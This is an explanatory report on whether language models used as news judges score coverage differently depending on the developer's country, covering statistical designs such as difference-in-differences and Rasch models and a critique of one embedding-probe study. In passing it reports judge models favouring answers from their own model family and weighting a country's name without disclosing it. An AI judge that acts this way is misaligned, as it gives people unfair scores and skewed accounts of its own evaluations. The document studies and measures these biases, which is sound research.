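# Geopolitical bias in language models that judge news coverage, and whether the developer's country shifts their scores

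## Automatic judges of news and what is meant by their national origin

Language models learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word, and most are then trained further to act as assistants. People know them mainly for writing text, but they can also judge it. For example, a user can give one a news article, ask how opinionated it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and get a score back. In this work, geopolitical bias means that the score depends on the countries involved, both the one in the story and the one the model comes from, and not only on how the article reads. People often suspect models of such bias. In 2025 UZH News, from the University of Zurich, noted that people often describe the Chinese model DeepSeek as pro-Chinese and OpenAI as "woke". Whether such a reputation carries over into the scores a model gives news articles is a narrower question and harder to test.

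An automatic judge is a language model, or a classifier built on one, that gives a text a score or label in place of a human rater. Computer scientists usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) distinguishes evaluators, which grade what another system or person has produced, from annotators, which label material for later analysis. News scoring combines the two, because a label such as "unreliable" also grades someone's work, unlike a topic label such as "economy".

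Researchers use these judges because news archives are too large for people to read. Wang, Haider and colleagues built the public tool described in *Media Bias Detector* (2025) around OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every day the model labels articles from ten publishers, including Breitbart and the Huffington Post, for topic, tone and political lean, and people review the labels. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) applied Google's Gemma 4 to 8,358 Albanian articles from a single month, so an American company's model judged Albania's press.

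Rating services have also begun to use AI. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* describes a public chart of news sources based on ratings by panels of at least three human analysts, one each from the left, centre and right. It also describes a separate feed of "human-plus-AI" article ratings for business customers. *The Business of Balance* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the company trained its AI model on its analysts' reviews. Wang and colleagues complain that commercial tools with AI features do not make clear which models they use. If so, outsiders cannot look up the country where the model was developed.

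Social media platforms judge posts, including news, on a far larger scale. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of human review requests. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research to guide platforms through the change.

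### One paragraph, scored two ways

Take an invented report from an invented border:

> Troops from Arvenia crossed the Sella river before dawn on Tuesday and fired on a Dorland border post, killing two guards, Dorland's defence ministry said. Arvenia called the account a fabrication. It was the third reckless provocation this month.

A prompted judge receives this text with an instruction in ordinary words, such as to rate subjectivity from 1 (only attributed or checkable statements) to 5 (mostly the writer's own opinion) and return only the number. A score of 3 would be reasonable, because the first two sentences attribute what they report, while the last uses "reckless provocation" in the reporter's own voice. The same judge might give the text a 2 for completeness, because it has one ministry's version, one denial and no independent account.

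Real instructions are often less detailed. The prompt in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an early version of a study by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, contains the text of an outlet's homepage and instructions to give a rating of "reliable" or "unreliable", a political orientation on a five-point scale and some keywords. It does not define "reliable". In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) gave their judges only the outlet's name, its country and a scale. When an instruction leaves a word undefined, the model has to rely on the meaning it learned in training, which could reflect a national habit of judgment.

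A probe works quite differently. It starts from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, worked with embeddings of 384 to 4,096 numbers per article, each list rescaled to the same overall length. The probe itself is a simple classifier that learns from human labels. Here the labels came from 658 news articles that people had marked from 1 to 5 on fifteen qualities; any mark above 2 counted as "yes". For each quality, a procedure called logistic regression looks for one weight per number in the embedding, plus a constant, that together best separate the "yes" articles from the "no" articles. A new text with embedding *x* then gets the score

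p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where *w* holds the weights, *b* is the constant, and w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up.

Suppose the embedding of the Sella paragraph had only three numbers, (0.48, −0.60, 0.64), and the weights for subjectivity were (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) with a constant of −1.0. The sum would be 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.32 − 1.0 = 1.18, which the formula converts to 0.76. This is the probe's estimate of the chance that human annotators would have marked the text above 2. It does not mean that the paragraph is 76% opinion, and it is not directly comparable with the prompted judge's 3.

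The annotators determine what "subjective" means, and the embedding model, which is never asked a question, only places the texts in a vector space. Two embedding models may therefore score the Sella paragraph differently because they arrange war reporting differently, or merely because weights fitted to 658 articles work poorly on an unfamiliar kind of text.

### What the scores measure

In the scheme that Yavuz and colleagues used, fluency means that sentences and paragraphs follow logically, completeness means that the article covers its topic comprehensively, and subjectivity is how opinionated the text is. Emotional tone has separate scores for positive and negative emotion. None of these qualities has an objectively right answer, though readers may agree on them. The annotators agreed most on emotion and subjectivity and less on fluency, even though fluency sounds more technical. Full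 agreement across all the qualities was 62.1%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also measured agreement between raters, using single sentences with ten or fifteen raters each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is) and 0.68 for toxicity. Human ratings are therefore a fairly reliable reference when two judges differ on emotional tone, but a weaker one when they differ on fluency.

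Left-right slant is harder to check. Wang and colleagues hold that media bias generally has no ground truth and that readers who think they see it are measuring from their own opinions, so their tool compares publishers with one another. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) takes labels from the rating company AllSides but treats them only as a practical reference. Foreign news adds another problem, because a scale from Democrat to Republican cannot record a slant towards Dorland or Arvenia, which is the slant that matters in the Sella paragraph.

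Credibility at least has written rules, though they differ between raters. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership. A site that scores 60 or more counts as reliable, according to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. Other raters use similar names for different measures. To compare their sources, Wenzel Neves and colleagues had to group "factual reporting", "trustworthiness" and "quality" under one heading. All of these ratings describe outlets, not individual claims. The claim that two guards died at the Sella is either true or false, but a judge that sees only the paragraph cannot check it.

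*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of language models as raters of news outlets. It gave the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets to six models: DeepSeek V3 from China, Mistral Large 2 from France and four American ones. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They disagreed more often about sites it rated reliable. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rated 35% of these as unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%, far more than the other four models did. These errors were most common for right-leaning sites.

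The researchers then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. The F1 score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and that of GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it catches; 1 is perfect.) Much of what looks like an assessment of content may therefore be recall of an outlet's reputation. This matters for tests of national bias because a model could mark down a Chinese or an American newspaper on its name alone.

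### Where a judge comes from

Developer origin is the country where the organisation that built the judging model is based: China for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the United States for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and France for Mistral. It is easy to look up, but it is a crude proxy for things that could affect a score, such as the mix of text the model learned from, the preferences of the people who gave feedback in its later training, and the laws its developer works under.

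A model's national origin can be unclear because its developer may have built it from an earlier model made in another country. The survey of multilingual judges lists several such cases. WalledGuard, a safety classifier, is built on Qwen, and Prometheus, a model trained to grade text, is built on Llama. Western companies also sell products built on Chinese models. A bias could come from the text the original model learned from or from the last developer's later training, and a study that records only where the company is based cannot separate the two. The service that runs the model is another possible source of bias, since its operator can add instructions or filters. Wenzel Neves and colleagues ran American and French models through the German cloud company IONOS, whereas Loru and colleagues ran DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service.

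"Western" is also a loose label. In Yavuz and colleagues' comparison, it covers two American firms, Snowflake and IBM. Their "Chinese" group consists of Qwen, BGE and Jina, although Jina AI was founded in Berlin. A gap between these groups is weak evidence of how a French or Canadian model would score.

The studies also included few Chinese models, if any. Loru and colleagues had one among six models, and Kennedy and colleagues had two among nine. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) had none, since all nine of its models came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. When DeepSeek is the only Chinese model in a sample, researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from its national origin or from something specific to DeepSeek.

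### Disagreement, national lines and error

Suppose a judge built in Arvenia scores the Sella paragraph 4 for subjectivity and a judge built in Dorland scores it 2. Any two models may disagree, so the gap alone doesn't show that the Arvenian model is protecting its own side. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten current models, six American and four Chinese, on isolated sentences in which no country had a stake. They did not group the models by country. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, in the same direction for both sentiment and toxicity. Their ratings differed from human ratings by only 0.11 points on average on a scale of 1 to 7, but two judges could differ by as much as 1.08 points on toxicity.

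The claim that judges disagree along national lines is stronger, and supporting it takes several judges from each country and articles about several countries. If the Arvenian judge also gives 4s to reports on floods and football, it is simply a harsh grader. The relevant part of the gap is the part that appears only when the story involves Arvenia or Dorland, which statisticians call an interaction. Some disagreements between models do not follow national lines. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged genuine entertainment stories as fake more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both American, showed no comparable difference. Likewise, the two harshest judges in Loru and colleagues' study were both American.

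We need an external standard to say that one of the judges is wrong. If a panel of careful readers settled on 3 for the Sella paragraph, both judges would be off by the same amount. Agreement between models from different countries doesn't prove them right either. All six models in Loru and colleagues' study, including the Chinese one and the French one, tended to fail right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable. If NewsGuard's ratings are sound, the models share an error that a comparison of Chinese with American scores could miss.

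### Judging a text and writing one

Much of the evidence on geopolitical bias in language models concerns what they write, such as answers to questions about disputed territory or articles produced on request. A slanted answer is reasonable grounds for suspecting the same model's scores, but it does not measure them. A judge works on a text that somebody else wrote and has only a few possible outputs, and a model that writes propaganda on request might still label propaganda correctly. Evidence from written answers is also unavailable for embedding models, because they do not generate text.

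Kennedy and colleagues tested both abilities in the same nine models. Each model labelled 12,000 American news articles as left, centre or right, then wrote short summaries of 1,000 others, sometimes with an instruction to slant them. xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese Qwen 3 labelled with similar accuracy (43% and 40%, where guessing would give 33%), but Grok was much better at slanting its summaries. When told to lean left, Grok did so in 95% of summaries and Qwen in 12%; when told to lean right, they did so in 83% and 7%. Model size may explain some of this gap, since the Qwen model had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Gemini 3 Pro judged which way each summary leaned, so the writing results also depend on an automatic judge.

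## How to tell a biased judge from a difference between articles

Suppose Chinese-built judges score coverage of the United States lower than Western-built judges score coverage of China. The Chinese-built judges may be biased against the United States, they may be harsh with everything, or the sampled articles about the United States may be worse. We can't tell which from these two averages alone, but we can partly separate the explanations by having both groups score coverage of both countries and comparing all four averages. Sports statisticians worked out much of this method because gymnastics and ski jumping also use judges who share a nationality with some of the competitors.

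### The parts of a score

A simple model treats the score *s* that a judge gives an article as a sum:

s = m + a + c + g + e

The general level, *m*, is the average score over all judges and articles. Severity, *a*, is how far a judge's scores are above or below that average, regardless of topic, so a harsh judge has a negative *a*. Article content, *c*, is the effect of anything in an article that shifts all the judges' scores together, such as clumsy sentences or loaded words. The origin-by-topic interaction, *g*, is how much judges from one country raise or lower their scores only when a story concerns a particular country, so this term includes home bias. The remainder, *e*, is noise.

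Noise is the easiest part to deal with, because repetition averages it out. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked chat models for their positions on seven US–China disputes, and repeated each question 64 times with small changes to the surrounding words. Variation between repeats made up about a quarter of the total variance.

Content is harder, because *c* includes quality and also any error that all the judges share, such as the harshness towards right-leaning outlets in Loru and colleagues' study.

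### Two groups of judges and two topics

The figures below are invented. They are average scores from 0 to 1 for a quality such as fluency, and every judge scored the same articles.

| | US coverage | China coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built judges | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Western-built judges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.565 |

The right-hand column shows a severity gap of −0.05, because Chinese-built judges average 0.54 and Western-built judges 0.59. The bottom row shows a content gap that is also −0.05, because US coverage averages 0.54 and China coverage 0.59.

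The interaction is the difference between US and China scores among Chinese-built judges, minus the same difference among Western-built judges. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Chinese-built judges score US coverage 0.08 below China coverage, and Western-built judges score it 0.02 below, so the interaction is −0.08 − (−0.02) = −0.06. Each group's scores are compared only with its own, so its overall severity cancels out. Both groups scored the same articles, so the effect of content cancels out too. The minus sign means that Chinese-built judges favor China coverage over US coverage more than Western-built judges do.

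Comparing scores on only one topic, or from only one group of judges, mixes bias with other differences. On US coverage alone, the two groups of judges differ by −0.08, but −0.05 of that comes from a difference in how severely they score in general. Among Chinese-built judges alone, the gap between the topics is also −0.08, but −0.05 of that comes from the content of the articles.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the within-judge shortcut can mislead. To test whether judges prefer answers from their own family, the researchers had four families of open models compare the families' answers in pairs, 9,312 times in all. The shortcut measures how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi, another Chinese family, looked neutral (−0.004), but Qwen had written the best answers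 and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076. That subtraction was enough on its own because each judge had the same total support to give, so none could be harsher than another. Judges of news can differ in harshness, so a study of them needs to subtract both within and between judges.

### A comparison that hides mutual bias

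Subtracting Western-built judges' scores on China coverage from Chinese-built judges' scores on US coverage doesn't measure the interaction between a judge's origin and the country covered, because that interaction cancels out. Yavuz and colleagues report such a difference, about −0.04 on average.

In a two-by-two table, each part of the score needs only one number, because the two groups lie equally far from the general level in opposite directions, and so do the two topics. Leaving out noise, the cells are:

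| | US coverage | China coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built judges | m + a + c + g | m + a − c − g |
| Western-built judges | m − a + c − g | m − a − c + g |

The comparison across the diagonal is (m + a + c + g) − (m − a − c + g) = 2a + 2c, where 2a is the severity gap and 2c is the content gap. The *g* term cancels because it has the same sign in both cells. In the worked example, the result is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, the sum of −0.05 from severity and −0.05 from content. The difference-in-differences, by contrast, equals 4g.

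Now suppose that every article deserves 0.55, and that each group adds 0.05 for coverage of its own country and takes 0.05 off coverage of its rival:

| | US coverage | China coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built judges | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Western-built judges | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Both groups are biased, and the diagonal comparison is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The difference-in-differences is −0.20.

A one-sided bias does affect the diagonal comparison. If Chinese-built judges give US coverage 0.52 and the other three cells are all 0.60, the comparison is −0.08. But it is also −0.08 if Chinese-built judges give everything 0.52 and Western-built judges give everything 0.60, or if all judges give US coverage 0.52 and China coverage 0.60. Separating these cases requires all four cells. The difference-in-differences, which uses them all, is −0.08 in the first case and zero in the other two.

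### Which side is biased

Even a clean interaction does not identify which judges are biased. In the first example, the −0.06 would vanish if Chinese-built judges had given US coverage 0.56 instead of 0.50. It would also vanish if they had given China coverage 0.52, if Western-built judges had given US coverage 0.52, or if Western-built judges had given China coverage 0.66. Each change corresponds to a different explanation of which judges are biased and about which country's coverage, and the four scores fit all of these explanations equally well.

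In gymnastics, a judge's bias can be separated from the quality of a routine because most of the judges who mark it come from countries with no stake in the result. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, studied panels of four to nine judges who marked the same routines. They used the panel's median mark as the measure of a routine's quality. They modeled each judge's mark as this median plus the judge's general tendency to mark high or low, a bonus for a compatriot, a possible penalty for the compatriot's closest rivals, and error. In men's artistic gymnastics, only 909 of the 46,748 marks went to a judge's compatriot, so the median mostly reflected judges from other countries. Judges in that discipline over-marked compatriots by about half the size of an ordinary judging error. Judges did not mark down the rivals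 in any discipline, and those in acrobatics and trampoline showed no national bias.

Home bias can be real but small. *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias* (2018) estimated that ski jumpers gain about 0.07 points from a compatriot judge, one-twelfth of the standard deviation of style marks. A study of automatic judges would miss a home bias of that size if it could detect only large effects.

An interaction can also arise without anything like loyalty. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, answers from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, per token (a word or piece of a word), as those from other families. Controlling for predictability cut the same-family effect by 61%. A Chinese-built model might likewise favour the phrasing of Chinese newspapers because it was trained on more of them.

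### Holding the article fixed

Comparing judges requires at least that they all score the same articles, since otherwise differences in content do not cancel. But the two topics will still differ in more than the country. For example, some of the models that Lai tested were harsher on entertainment stories than on hard news. If the US articles in a sample include more celebrity news, such models will produce an interaction between judge and topic even if they have no bias about the United States.

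Control topics that neither side has a stake in, such as floods in other countries, help to show whether the unusual scores are on US or China coverage. If Chinese-built judges score flood reports 0.02 lower than Western-built judges do, that is their ordinary severity. Their gap on China coverage is also −0.02, so the −0.06 difference between their US and China gaps comes entirely from US coverage. If they score flood reports 0.08 lower, their gap on US coverage is normal and the anomaly is in China coverage. This comparison works only if the control topics really are neutral, and it does not show whether Chinese-built or Western-built judges are responsible.

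In a name swap, the researcher exchanges the countries in a text and has the same judge score both versions. The judge's severity affects both scores equally and the content is nearly identical, so any gap that repeats across many texts is a response to the country's name.

Changing the country named in a text can also change what readers infer about the rest of the scenario. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines this problem in surveys about hypothetical countries. Calling a country "a democracy" also changes where respondents think it is, so a difference in their answers may come from the imagined location rather than from democracy. The comparison lacks what the paper calls information equivalence, which requires the two versions to leave all other beliefs about the scenario unchanged. In a news text, replacing Russia with Canada as the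 country whose troops crossed a border changes how likely the raid is, how large the army is and how free the reporters were.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about a background fact that the change should not affect. For a judge of news, one could ask how long the conflict has lasted and check that the answer is the same for both versions. They also tested three remedies. Telling people to think in the abstract did not work, and spelling out background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Describing a scenario in which chance decides the feature of interest reduced most of the unwanted differences but introduced other problems. It would also be difficult to use here, because it's hard to imagine a news report in which chance decides who invaded.

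Automatic swaps can also spoil the text. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset built by replacing names in passages, turned the Chicago White Sox into "the Amritsar White Sox". A judge that marks such a sentence down is reacting to nonsense, which may be more common for some countries than for others.

Masking hides the country names before the judges score the text again. If the difference-in-differences shrinks, the names caused at least part of it. If it persists, the judges may be reacting to the writing, or they may have inferred the country from a city, a title or a date. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, around 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine thought of specific countries even though they were asked not to. Language models may well do this more often because they are trained on so much news.

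Replacing a real country with a fictional one removes its history as well as its name. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used invented pairs such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real pairs with calm relations such as France and Germany, to measure how inconsistent models are when little is at stake. A model has no information about Estrygon, so comparing Estrygon with Russia measures the effect of everything the model has learned about Russia, fair or unfair. Invented names may also have associations of their own. For example, "Arvenia" in the Sella paragraph differs from "Armenia" by one letter.

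### Whether a scale works alike for every judge

Educational testing has long dealt with a similar problem, called differential item functioning. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that a test question shows it when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. A difference between the groups' averages is not enough to show it, because the groups may differ in ability. When models judge news, the judges correspond to test takers, their general leniency to ability, and topics to questions. The test is then whether equally lenient judges from different countries score a topic differently.

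The method needs anchors, which are questions that work the same way for both groups and so put them on a common scale. In news scoring, the anchors are control topics. Wallin and Huang give an example in which one group has an extra advantage of (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) on five questions, in units of log-odds. An analyst who wrongly uses the fifth question as the anchor gets (−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0) instead, and the group seems 0.8 more able than it is. The first three questions, which are fair, now look unfair to that group, and both versions fit the data perfectly. Similarly, a carelessly chosen control topic would make a judge look biased against neutral coverage.

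When nobody knows which topics are neutral, one option is to use the median topic as the zero point. In the example, this recovers the true values because three of the five are zero. The method fails if most topics are contested, as they tend to be in studies of geopolitical bias.

Judges may also interpret the words on the scale differently. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and compared the ratings with a scale calibrated on human raters. They used a Rasch model, which splits the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one into the comment's hatefulness, the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold for each step. After allowing for each model's severity, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question still differed from the human pattern. The models were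 more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Two judges could likewise score "subjectivity" differently because they set different thresholds for it, whatever country the story is about.

Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for the group that each comment targeted, and 82 of 126 combinations of model and group were significant. If countries replaced the targeted groups, the same term would measure *g* for each judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a Rasch model without this term to ratings of summaries. Such a model separates severity from quality but leaves any national bias in the unexplained remainder.

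### Human yardsticks

Human ratings can reveal errors that all the judges share. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human scale predicted. If the study had compared the models only with one another, this shared tendency would have looked like a property of the comments.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratings to test whether models favour their own answers. It predicts a judge's score as the sum of a constant for that judge, the human score multiplied by a slope, and a bonus if the answer comes from the judge or its family. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25, so an answer that humans rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if a model outside its family did.

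The slope matters for news too, because judges with different slopes can produce an interaction without any bias. Suppose human readers correctly rate the US articles 0.10 lower than the China articles. If each one-point change in human ratings shifts Chinese-built judges' scores by 0.8 points and Western-built judges' scores by 0.2, Chinese-built judges will put US coverage 0.08 lower and Western-built judges 0.02 lower, which is exactly the pattern in the first table. The −0.06 interaction would then mean only that Western-built judges are less sensitive to quality.

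The human scores used to check the judges may also favor the readers' own country. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which people labelled comments differently when the target was a group they belonged to. Suppose a panel of American readers gives the US articles 0.58 and the China articles 0.60. Western-built judges would then appear unbiased, and all the bias would seem to lie with the Chinese-built ones. If a panel of Chinese readers gave 0.50 and 0.58, the conclusion would be reversed. A study therefore needs readers from both countries, and preferably from a third. If the panels disagree, the study can show which country's readers a judge agrees with, but not which judge is right.

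Human ratings are also noisy. The three annotators in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study gave identical marks 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. Alpha drops sharply when nearly all marks are high. Using noisy ratings to control for quality removes too little of the quality difference between articles, and some of what remains can be mistaken for bias.

### Counting developers, not articles

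A study that scores 100,000 articles can still provide little evidence about the effect of national origin if it includes only a few developers, because origin is a property of the developer. Scoring more articles gives a more precise estimate of how DeepSeek differs from GPT, but not of how Chinese developers in general differ from American ones.

Each developer gets a single number, its average score for US coverage minus its average for China coverage. The difference-in-differences is the gap between the Chinese and Western averages of these numbers. If developers within a country vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, then with three developers on each side the standard error is √(0.04²/3 + 0.04²/3), or about 0.033, even with unlimited articles. A result of −0.06 would be less than two standard errors from zero. With ten developers on each side, the standard error would fall to 0.018,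 and the same result would be convincing.

Guey and colleagues calculated this kind of number for each model by subtracting its average position on trade and the dollar from its average position on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Positions ranged from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). The difference averaged 1.09 for American models and 0.10 for Chinese models, which gives a difference-in-differences of 0.99. The p-value was about 0.02, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur about 2% of the time if a model's origin made no difference. The study measured opinions rather than news scores, but the same method can be used on news scores.

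The choice of unit of analysis can greatly change the p-value. For the overall gap between the five Chinese and five American models, treating each combination of model, topic, language and framing as independent gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A test that ranked the ten models gave 0.0079. That is the lowest value such a test can reach, because ten ranked models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those place one group entirely above the other. Guey and colleagues describe their sample as one model per developer, but two of the American models came from OpenAI. Comparing the five Chinese developers with the four American ones raises the minimum to 0.016. Yavuz and colleagues' 22 embedding models came from only five developers, split three to two, so a rank test on developers could not give a p-value below 0.2.

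Even a complete separation between the groups would not prove that nationality is the cause. Developers also differ in model size, training methods and safety rules, so Guey and colleagues call their own result an association. In Sachdeva and Boudol's data, more capable models generally needed more evidence than less capable ones before rating comments about Black people as hateful. If the Chinese models in a study happen to be the less capable ones, a similar split would look like a national difference. Testing several models of different sizes from each developer would help separate the effect of capability from that of nationality.

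### When a country name is evidence

Whether a judge is biased when it responds to a country's name depends on what it is rating. Fluency, emotional tone and subjectivity depend on the wording. "Reckless provocation" is equally opinionated whether the troops come from China or Canada, so if swapping the country's name changes these scores, the judge is flawed.

Two articles that differ only in the countries they name can deserve different credibility scores. A report that Iceland's army has invaded a neighbour deserves a low score because Iceland has no standing army. When a ministry issues a statement, its record and the freedom of the press that repeats the statement are also relevant. Abboud and colleagues found that some models rejected a conflict scenario as false when one country was the attacker but accepted it when the roles were reversed. The models may have been correcting a claim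 that conflicted with information they had learned. When the researchers told them to accept the stated facts, three of the seven models treated the countries more evenly.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had models rate identical policies with different countries named as supporters. The paper accepts that trust in a supporter can matter to whether a policy works, but objects that a model may apply this judgment without being asked and without disclosing how much weight it carries. When a model judges news, lowering an article's score because of its source is fair if the reduction is based on the source's record and applies equally to sources with the same record from any country, but unfair if the source's country alone is enough to cause it.

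Legitimate evidence should also be the same for every judge. If Dorland's defence ministry often lies, all judges should lower their scores for stories that rely on its claims, and the effect belongs in *c*. If Chinese-built and Western-built judges discount the ministry by different amounts, at least one group gives the ministry's record the wrong weight or lacks information about it. Finding out which requires checking the ministry's past statements.

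## Chinese and Western embedding models scoring the same synthetic news

*Geopolitical Parallax*, released by Yavuz and colleagues in August 2025, tested whether Chinese and Western models score the same news differently. The researchers trained probes on 22 embedding models and used them to score machine-written paragraphs about China, Palestine and the United States. The two groups of models differed by up to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers concluded that the differences follow the models' geopolitical origin. This is the most direct test of the question so far, but the published figures do not separate national bias from a general difference between the models or between the texts. The two groups are also less clearly Chinese and Western than their labels suggest.

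### The human ratings

The probes were trained on human ratings of Yahoo News articles, which Arapakis, Peleja and colleagues collected for *Linguistic Benchmarks of Online News Article Quality* (2016). They downloaded 13,319 English articles over two weeks, removed those under 150 or over 800 words, and sampled 561 from the 15 most common genres. One of ten hired experts and one of the researchers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on overall quality and 14 narrower aspects. The experts had backgrounds in journalism, computational linguistics or media monitoring.

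The probes for all 22 models were trained on these same ratings, so a Chinese-built model's scores in this study do not reflect the standards of Chinese readers.

Yavuz and colleagues report that the dataset has 658 articles averaging 434 words, while Arapakis and colleagues report 561 averaging 413. Yavuz and colleagues do not explain the difference. They count every rating above 2 as a "yes" and call the resulting labels balanced. In the original data, however, 179 articles had low overall quality (1 or 2), 298 medium (3) and 84 high (4 or 5), so this cutoff would put 68% of them in the "yes" group. A probe trained on these labels learns to separate poor articles from the rest, but it does not learn to tell good articles from mediocre ones.

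High-quality articles averaged 718 words and low-quality ones 214, so a probe can predict quality partly from any information about length in the embeddings.

### How accurate the probes are

Yavuz and colleagues tested each probe by five-fold cross-validation. They trained it on four-fifths of the articles, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every article had been in the test group once. They report weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" articles, weighted by how common each answer is.

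The scores ranged from 0.56 for formality, with one of IBM's Granite models, to 0.82 for positive emotion, with the largest Qwen model. For overall quality, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. If 68% of articles are a "yes", a probe that always answers "yes" would get 0.55. So the probes detect something, but they make many mistakes even on the kind of article they were trained on.

The two groups were about equally accurate. For subjectivity, the models labelled Chinese averaged 0.77 and those labelled Western averaged 0.76. A large gap between their subjectivity scores is therefore unlikely to be caused by one group's probes being less accurate.

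Yavuz and colleagues nevertheless see a possible regional pattern in whether a Chinese or Western model scores best on each quality, and they count subjectivity as a Western strength. The top two subjectivity scores were 0.785, for a Western model from Snowflake, and 0.784, for a Chinese model from Qwen. The seven BGE models, all from one developer, varied far more, from 0.64 to 0.77 on overall quality.

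### The paragraphs

Zephyr-7B-Alpha, a small chat model available from the company Hugging Face, generated all 4,664 paragraphs: 1,357 about China, 1,929 about Palestine and 1,378 about the United States. The researchers used prompts with a placeholder for the country's name and filled in each of the three names. They mention three kinds of framing but describe only the one they label harmful, which called for subtly discriminatory or stereotyped stories about the country.

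The researchers changed the name in the prompt and Zephyr wrote a new text each time, so the published examples differ in more than the name. The China example attacks a government from outside, describing "this regime" crushing protests in Hong Kong. The US example is angrier and attacks a government from inside, calling "our political leaders" corrupt puppets of the rich without ever naming the country. The Palestine example describes the conflict there as a breeding ground for extremism that endangers people around the world.

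The paragraphs also differ from the articles the probes were trained on. The three examples are about 40 to 70 words long, a small fraction of the length of a typical rated article. The study includes no human ratings of the paragraphs, so it is unclear whether a probe for completeness or technicality still works on texts this short.

### The reported gaps

The central measure is what the researchers call the parallax delta:

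Δ(t, l) = p̄(Chinese, t, l) − p̄(Western, t, l)

Here *t* is a topic, *l* is a label such as "fluency", and p̄ is a group's average probe score. The researchers averaged each model's scores over all the paragraphs on a topic, then averaged those results over the models in the group. A negative delta means that the Western group's average score was higher.

For Palestine, both groups scored the same paragraphs. In the second comparison, which the paper calls cross-topic, the Chinese group scored US paragraphs and the Western group scored China paragraphs, so *t* differs between the two sides of the subtraction. The table lists the gaps for which the paper gives a number and shows a dash for the others.

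| Label | Palestine, scored by both groups | Chinese group on US minus Western group on China |
|---|---|---|
| Average over labels | −0.029 | −0.043 |
| Fluency | −0.046 | −0.085 |
| Subjectivity | −0.109 | – |
| Positive emotion | −0.064 | – |
| Attractiveness | −0.052 | – |
| Popularity | −0.050 | – |
| Descriptiveness | +0.028 | – |
| Novelty | +0.041 | – |
| Technicality | – | −0.102 |
| Conciseness | – | −0.096 |
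| Overall quality | – | −0.090 |
| Negative emotion | – | +0.041 |

The averages in the first row are hard to interpret because a low score is bad on some labels and good on others. Low fluency is a flaw in a news report, while low subjectivity is usually a strength, but both lower the average.

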